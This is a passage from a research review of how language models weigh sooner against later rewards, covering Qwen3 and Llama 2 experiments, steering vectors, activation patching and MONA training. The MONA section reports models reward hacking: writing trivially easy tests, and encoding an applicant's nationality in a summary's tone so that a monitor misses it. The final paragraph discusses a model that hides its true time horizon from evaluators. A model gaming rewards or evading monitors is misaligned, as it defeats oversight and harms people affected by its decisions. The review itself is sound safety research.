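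| 5 years | 0 | 40 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 45 |

The fall from 82% to 50% after the update reflects a loss of order stability rather than a shorter horizon. With a two-year deadline, the original version consistently chose the ten-year investment in 31 pairs. In those pairs, the later version chose neither investment consistently and instead took whichever was listed first. If its horizon had shortened, some pairs would have moved to the six-month investment. A model that always takes the first option scores 50% whatever its horizon, because each investment is listed first in half the prompts.

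For the same reason, the later version's higher coherence score doesn't mean it respected these deadlines better. Like the original, it consistently chose the six-month investment in only three pairs at one year and in none at two or five years.

The update did improve choices at shorter deadlines. With a six-month deadline, the later version chose the six-month investment every time, and with a three-month deadline it did so consistently in 40 pairs, up from 15. Neither investment pays out within three months, but the six-month one comes closer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the later version has three modes: it takes the six-month investment at short deadlines, the option listed first at deadlines of one to five years, and the ten-year investment from ten years up. This slightly oversimplifies the results, because with a one-month deadline the order of the options still decided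 33 of the 48 pairs.

They suggest that training the model only for direct answers replaced a gradual response to the deadline with something like a lookup table. That may be right, but the update may have changed other things. According to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, Alibaba has not disclosed the training data and methods for the 235-billion-parameter models in the same update. If the same is true of the small model, nobody outside the company can tell which change mattered.

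The finding also comes from a single model size. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe a comparison across three sizes, but they list a 2507 version only at 4 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen team released the 2507 update at 4, 30 and 235 billion, so the two smaller models have no later version to test. The 30-billion-parameter model would be a useful check, and so would Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had no post-training and which Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not test.

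### Training a model on the questions

An older experiment comes closer to the ideal because its training step is known. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) trained two copies of Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions from the myopic-reward set, one to pick the smaller, sooner reward and the other to pick the larger, later one. Each copy went through the questions once. Training on 1,000 such questions took about ten minutes on two GPUs.

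They then tested the copies on 50 new questions, both as multiple choice and as open-ended questions. GPT-4 rated the open-ended replies for short-term focus on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Version of Llama 2 7B Chat | Probability of the impatient option | Short-term focus of free replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| Trained to pick the sooner reward | 0.99 | 3.50 |
| Trained to pick the later reward | 0.00 | 0.92 |

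The training almost completely determined the multiple-choice answers but changed the free-text replies much less. Even the copy that nearly always picked the sooner reward usually wrote fairly patient replies. The two measures had also differed before the training. The model favoured the impatient option in multiple choice, but when asked whether it wanted a small cake now or a larger one later, it wrote that it would rather have the larger one.

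After training for patience, impatience was still easy to bring back in the model's free replies. Adding a steering vector for myopic reward to the copy trained to wait raised the score of its free replies from 0.92 to 6.00, but raised its probability of picking the impatient option in multiple choice only to 0.01. Steering can also change a model's answers about time without any training, as Mráz and Shenk showed with Qwen3.

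Llama 2 is an old model, but the experiment shows how a score can be misread. Anthropic published the myopic-reward questions in 2022, so newer models may have been trained on them or on similar questions. A newer model might then score as patient only because it had learned the expected answers.

Panickssery and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, but they studied internal activations rather than patience. Steering vectors computed from the base model also worked on the chat model, especially in the middle layers. Post-training therefore seems to have kept much of how the model represents the behaviours they studied. The two versions could still give quite different answers, because post-training can change how a model uses a representation without changing the representation.

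### Training in a chosen preference

The copies of Llama 2 learned to pick one kind of answer every time. Giving a model a particular discount rate is harder, because the model has to take the sooner reward for some offers and wait for others. The closest parallel is an experiment in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), which was about risk rather than time.

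They offered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pairs of portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation in percent, and had it answer with one letter. They assumed that a portfolio's value to the chooser is:

value = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the degree of risk aversion. Suppose a safe portfolio has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one has 12% and 40%. With a β of 0.0001, the risky portfolio is worth 11.8 and the safe one 5.0. With a β of 0.0045, the risky portfolio is worth 4.2 and the safe one 4.4, so the chooser narrowly prefers the safe one.

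Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of the model towards each of these two values of β. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the odds that a chooser with the target β would pick A over B, then adjusted the model to bring its odds closer to those. The copies were therefore trained on how strongly to prefer an option as well as which one to pick.

On new pairs of portfolios, the estimated β was 0.000087 for the first copy and 0.00456 for the second, compared with about 0.009 before training. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but both fall outside the intervals implied by their reported standard errors. The differences are small in practice, at 13% of the target for the first copy and 1% for the second.

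The training also made both copies less likely to favour one of two identical portfolios because of its position. Their scores rose from 0.84 to about 0.99, where 1 means no preference for either position. Post-training can therefore reduce order effects as well as create them. However, the more risk-averse copy became less consistent on another measure, as adding a clearly worse third portfolio shifted its odds between the other two more than it had before training.

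The same method could be used to train towards a discount rate. For a choice between a sum S now and a sum L after a delay t, the target would be:

log-odds of taking S = κ × (S − L / (1 + kt))

The trainer chooses k, and κ sets how sharply the odds respond to a difference in value. Given a choice between $60 now and $100 in 90 days, a model trained with a k of 0.013 per day would learn to take the $60, while one trained with a k of 0.0016 would learn to wait.

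Success on new offers would still be limited evidence of a new time preference, because Buchanan and Foster's new pairs had the same format as the training pairs and the model answered with a single letter, without reasoning. The Llama 2 results are a reason to check whether a trained discount rate also appears in free replies and multi-step tasks.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can also change the period over which training counts a reply's consequences. *Position* (2026) argues that this period is too short in ordinary post-training, and that models should be trained to improve users' long-term well-being. Human raters usually compare replies within a single session, which favours agreement and reassurance over advice that would help the user later. The paper's argument is about incentives, and it does not measure any model's horizon. A model trained on such ratings could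 still recommend saving for a pension if raters like that advice.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the short optimisation but have the rater look ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase this sum:

reward now + γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after that + …

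MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + approval now

The approval is a score for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, which the overseer must give without seeing the outcome. Training then never reinforces an action because of a later reward, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0.

An agent trained like this can still act patiently. In the marshmallow task, eating earns one point now and waiting earns nothing, so one-step training without approval would teach an agent to eat. If the overseer gave 1.5 points of approval each time the agent waited, the same training would teach it to wait all 20 minutes. An observer would infer a γ above 0.966 per step from the agent's choices, although the training used a γ of 0 and the foresight came from the overseer.

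### What one-step training prevented

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its developers would not want. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could strengthen earlier actions.

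In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. This version earned more reward than the one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

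In the second, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to pass the nationality on through the tone of its summary, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with suspicion. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality did not catch this. Changing the nationality on the applications made the ordinary model's decisions much less accurate but did not affect the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without that information.

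These two experiments show that MONA removed a kind of planning across steps, but they don't test patience in the usual sense. An easy test earned as much immediate reward as a thorough one, and a slanted summary lost no reward as long as the monitor missed it. The ordinary models therefore gave up no reward in the first step to gain more in the second.

The third environment did include a small sacrifice. A simple program, not a language model, moved boxes around a grid and earned a point for pushing one into a hole. The game ended if a camera detected this. The program could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box, but it lost 0.01 points for every extra move. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many future steps the training counted, and the program learned to block the camera only when that number was large enough. This is the most direct evidence here that the length of the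 training horizon changes what an agent learns to do, although it comes from a toy problem.

Approval has to stay independent of outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model in training then learned to slant its summaries to influence the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

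None of the three experiments measured a stated horizon or a discount rate, so they don't show whether MONA would make a model describe itself as less patient or take $60 now over $100 later. MONA removes one incentive to plan across steps, but a model may still act on long-range goals it learned in earlier training. It also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers. It can reduce performance too, because the agent won't learn a good long-term strategy if its overseer doesn't recognise it as good. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for later ones whose plans people could no longer evaluate.

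## Where time horizon is represented in a model, and what changing it does

A researcher can alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, without retraining it. When Mráz and Shenk did this to Qwen3-32B, the smallest later sum it would wait for changed by a factor of about seven. It is less certain that they altered the model's time horizon, because the same intervention may have changed how urgent its answers were.

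### Building a steering vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. A long list of numbers represents the token (2,560 of them in Qwen3-4B), and each layer adds something to that list. To build a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on many pairs of short-term and long-term answers, records the list at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activation on long-term answers − average activation on short-term answers

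Suppose the list had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on long-term answers and (1, 1) on short-term ones. Then v is (2, 0), because only the first number differs. The researcher scales v to a length of 1 and adds a multiple of it while the model writes:

new activation = activation + α × v / |v|

Here |v| is the length of v. An α of 10 raises the first number by 10 and doesn't change the second. A negative α pushes the model towards short-term answers.

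Averaging over many pairs cancels out the peculiarities of individual pairs, but not a difference that all the pairs share. If the long-term answers are also calmer or more abstract, v will contain that difference too.

### Early results on the myopic-reward questions

Panickssery and colleagues used this method on Llama 2 in 2023. Each pair repeated the same myopic-reward question, followed once by the letter of the sooner reward and once by the letter of the later one. The team subtracted in the opposite direction, so adding their vector makes the model less patient. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the sooner reward on 50 new questions, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question).

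| System prompt | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Asks for the sooner reward | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Asks for the later reward | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The prompt alone made the model much less patient than the vector alone did (0.81 against 0.66). But subtracting the vector undid nearly all of the prompt's effect, so steering can override an instruction. Larger multiples of the vector made the model's free-form replies worse.

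*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that steering can also have no effect on some questions, or even push the answer the wrong way. Across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, the thesis found that steering was more reliable when the differences within the individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Vectors built for the same behaviour from seven prompt formats pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector that works is not necessarily *the* direction in which a model represents something.

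### Qwen3-32B and the horizon of a text

Mráz and Shenk built their vector from general questions about short-term and long-term thinking. One question is what to consider when developing a roadmap, and the two answers are "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" and "What position we want in 10 years". They used 400 such questions to build the vector and kept 100 for testing. They also wrote 300 implicit questions, which contain no time words. One of these is about the first priority when a system fails, and the two answers are to contain the spreading damage or to redesign the architecture so that the failure doesn't recur.

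They first used the vector as a probe, classifying each answer by how far its activations lay in the vector's direction. At the best layers, this correctly classified 96% of the explicit answers and 77% of the implicit ones. Guessing would get 50%, so the result on implicit answers shows that the vector captured more than words such as "days" and "years".

However, Mráz and Shenk supplied these answers themselves, and the model only read them. The probe therefore shows that Qwen3-32B distinguishes long-term text from short-term text, but this is not evidence that the model is patient.

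To test whether the vector affects choices, Mráz and Shenk added it to the model's activations while the model chose between two answers. At layer 44 of 64, the model picked the long-term answer to 77% of the explicit test questions without steering, 93% when steered towards the long term and 34% when steered towards the short term. The added vector was 36% to 63% as long as the activations, depending on the layer. A vector that long might change the answers whatever its direction, so they also tried random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the real one. None of those changed the share of long-term answers by more than 5.6 percentage points.

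The result was weaker on the implicit questions. At layer 44, steering in one direction rather than the other still made a difference of 36.5 points, but at layer 24 the difference was only 4.6 points, which a random vector could have produced.

### From general advice to money

The more demanding test used their questions about taking money now or later, which were unlike any used to build the vector. The table shows the results at layer 40, averaged over all delays, using the multiplier described earlier.

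| Steering | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the immediate one | Answers choosing the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Towards the long term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The model therefore required an average of $834, $267 or $112 later to give up $100 now. Most of the change came at long delays. For a ten-year wait, the model steered towards the short term took the money now even when the later sum was 100 times as large. When steered towards the long term, it needed at most about 1.8 times the immediate sum, a return of less than 6% a year. This is close to the rates that many newer models accepted in the litmus test without steering.

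Across the layers, steering towards the short term gave a multiplier 4.6 to 14.5 times as high as steering towards the long term. Random vectors again had much smaller effects, with ratios between 0.4 and 1.7, and didn't consistently change the multiplier in one direction.

This is good evidence that the vector affects something money choices depend on, but weaker evidence that the model became patient. The later sum was larger in seven of every eight questions, so a model that ignored the delay and took the larger sum would choose "later" 87.5% of the time and have a multiplier of about 1.005. Under strong long-term steering, Qwen3-32B came fairly close to those figures, so it may have either given the future more weight or stopped considering the delay.

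The best layers also differed between the two tests. Layer 44 had the largest effect on the general questions but the smallest on the money test when Mráz and Shenk repeated that test with random sampling. The ratio was about 4 at layer 44 and about 14 at layer 32. If the vector changed a single quantity behind both kinds of choice, we would expect the same layers to work best for both. This is only a hint that it doesn't, because each layer has its own vector, and some vectors may contain more of what matters for money than others.

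Mráz and Shenk did not compare steering with telling the model to think long-term. An instruction might have worked as well as steering, given the effect of a system prompt on Llama 2.

### Better travel plans

Mráz and Shenk then steered the model on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model must plan a trip of several days, including transport, hotels, meals and attractions, within a budget and other constraints. They ran 180 requests at each steering strength and measured the share of commonsense checks that the plans passed. They chose this partial score because the unsteered model almost never produced a plan that met every requirement.

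Moderate steering towards the long term raised the score, and steering towards the short term lowered it. The strongest long-term steering also lowered it, probably because it made the text less coherent.

The improvement is interesting because the task didn't ask the model about its time preferences. But the task also didn't offer a smaller reward for stopping early, so the model didn't have to give anything up to write a better plan. Long-term answers in the training pairs also tend to be more systematic, and writing more systematically would probably reduce mistakes in an itinerary whatever the model's time horizon. The total score doesn't show which checks changed, and Mráz and Shenk report random-vector controls only for the other two tests.

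### Finding the layers in Qwen3-4B

Steering shows that a vector can change a model's choice, but it doesn't show how the model ordinarily chooses. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to find out how the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 does this. They chose this version partly because it answers without a reasoning stage, which makes it easier to line up the tokens of two prompts.

Their most direct method is activation patching. In one example, two prompts offer $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years. One of them adds a deadline of eight months, and the model chooses the $20,000. Without the deadline, it chooses the $500,000. The researchers run the prompt without the deadline, but at one layer they paste in activations from the run with it. They then measure how far the model's leaning towards the $20,000 moves:

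recovery = (patched − without deadline) / (with deadline − without deadline)

If the leaning is −4 without the deadline, +4 with it and +2 after patching, then patching restores 6 of the 8 points of difference, a recovery of 0.75. In this example, recovery rose from about 0.1 at layer 20 to about 1 at layer 24, so the deadline changed the decision mostly between those layers.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated this on 71 pairs of prompts and compared the results with those of other methods, including attribution, which estimates the same effects with less compute. The table lists attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, separately from feed-forward blocks, which process each token on its own.

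| Method | Material | Strongest attention layers | Strongest feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | General questions | 22, 24 | 34, 35 |
| Attribution | Investments with deadlines | 20 to 24 | 31 |
| Patching | Investments with deadlines | 24, 21 | 35, 31 |
| Patching | Classifying a goal as short-term or long-term | 24, 26, 30 | 18, 8 to 11, 27 |

Probes, which don't separate the two kinds of component, did best at layer 26. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the methods converge on layers 17 to 35. Those layers make up more than half of the model, so this convergence is weaker evidence than the agreement on attention at layer 24, which is more specific and harder to attribute to chance.

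Layer 24 probably doesn't specialise in time preference, however. It was also the most important attention layer when the model only had to say whether cooking a warm dinner or becoming a top chef is a short-term goal, which involves no preference. It may hold a representation of time that both tasks use, or it may just be where the model selects an answer. Layers 19 to 31 also hold information unrelated to time, since probes could tell from them, with about 95% accuracy, whether a chain of calculations contained an earlier mistake.

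Much of the map may also describe how the model reads a deadline. In 57 of the pairs, both prompts had a deadline, and patching either attention or the feed-forward blocks had strong effects. In the ten pairs where neither prompt had one, the effect came mainly from attention at layers 21 and 22, and patching the feed-forward blocks had little effect. Those ten pairs come closest to testing the model's own time preference, but they are a very small sample.

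The same team patched nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Attention mattered most about 60% to 70% of the way through every model. Patching the best attention layer recovered around 90% of the effect in the smallest models, but only 20% to 30% in those with 4 billion parameters or more. The figures for the smallest models are unreliable because some of those models barely distinguished the two prompts. If the trend is real, the decision is more spread out in larger models and will be harder to locate in the largest ones.

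### Where a deadline becomes a choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also collected the model's activations from 4,588 investment prompts, with deadlines from one second to five centuries, and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. The activations fell along a curve, roughly in order of deadline.

The choice appeared later in the prompt. At the marker that ends the user's turn, the activations were still in order of deadline, but those for prompts that led to a short-term choice overlapped heavily with those for prompts that led to a long-term one. Within the next three tokens, which only mark the start of the assistant's reply, the activations separated into two groups by choice. The model has therefore turned a graded horizon into a choice between two options before it writes a word, and attention seems to do the conversion.

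These plots are descriptive, and the researchers did not formally test how well the groups separate. At the last of these tokens, the two groups are already separate in the early layers, even though patching before layer 19 had little effect on the choice. This early separation may come from features of the prompt that predict the choice rather than from the choice itself.

At deadlines of one to five years, the model's choice depended mostly on the order of the options. This is more puzzling given that the model represents time horizon on a graded scale, so it had information about the deadline that it did not use well.

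### Why the best layer to read is not the best to steer

The probes in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 were most accurate at layer 26, where they sorted 99.2% of implicit answers correctly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues built a steering vector at that layer and added it at layers 19 to 27. They measured the margin between the average log-probabilities of the long-term and short-term answers, which was 0.17 without steering. At a strength of 20, steering raised the margin to about 0.7 when applied at layers 19 to 22, but only to 0.40 at layer 26.

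Free replies followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated replies to 13 prompts from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At a strength of 50, steering at layer 19 moved the average rating up by 2.3 or down by 5.7, depending on the direction, while steering at layer 26 moved it up by 1.0 or down by 0.1. When asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the model wrote about resilience and shared purpose when steered towards the long term, and about immediate communication and deadlines when steered towards the short term. At a strength of 60, the replies became incoherent.

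The researchers suggest that the model works out its choice at layers 19 to 24 and has finished by layer 26. A change at layer 20 still passes through the attention at layers 21 and 24, while a change at layer 26 comes too late to affect the choice. This explanation fits the patching results well.

There may be simpler explanations. Activations usually grow from layer to layer (in Qwen3-32B, their average length rose from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48), so a push of the same size is relatively weaker in later layers. Probe accuracy also differs little between these layers. The test set had 120 answers, so 99.2% means one error, and accuracy was already above 95% from about layer 17, so the probe also works well at layers 19 to 22. Even at the first layer, it got about 80% right, which suggests that many of the answers can be classified by their wording.

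In Qwen3-32B the order was reversed. The explicit answers were easiest to read at layer 24, while steering changed choices on the general questions most at layer 44. The two studies built their vectors differently, and Mráz and Shenk did not test layers before 24. Even so, steering a few layers before the best probe does not work best in both models.

### One horizon or several?

The same kind of vector changed Qwen3-32B's general advice, money choices and travel plans. The simplest explanation is that the model uses a common representation of time horizon for all three. Mráz and Shenk are cautious about this explanation because their long-term answers were also often more abstract and preventive, and their short-term answers more urgent and reactive.

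The money results are evidence that the vector changes more than style, since the replies were only a few words long and the choice itself changed. But the vector could still be changing urgency, because a model pushed towards urgent answers would also take the money now. One way to separate urgency from time horizon would be to build a vector from pairs of urgent and calm answers that all concern next week. If that vector changed the money choices just as much, "time horizon" would be the wrong name for what Mráz and Shenk steered.

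Neither study shows whether a model's stated horizon and its behavior in a task depend on the same representation. The money questions are hypothetical choices, nobody asked the steered models to state their horizons, and neither team steered a model in a task where waiting has a downside. The marshmallow task would be an easy first test. If there is one shared horizon, a vector that shortens the horizon a model states should also raise the sum it demands for waiting and make it eat the marshmallow sooner. If the vector changed the model's answers to questions but not how long it waited, it would be acting on how the model talks about time.

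Mráz and Shenk point out that a model whose internal time horizon differs from the one it presents to users would be hard to assess from its outputs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest monitoring the internal representation of time horizon instead. But a probe trained on long-term and short-term text may detect only the horizon of the text, so it could classify a model with distant goals as short-sighted when the model is writing a short-term answer.
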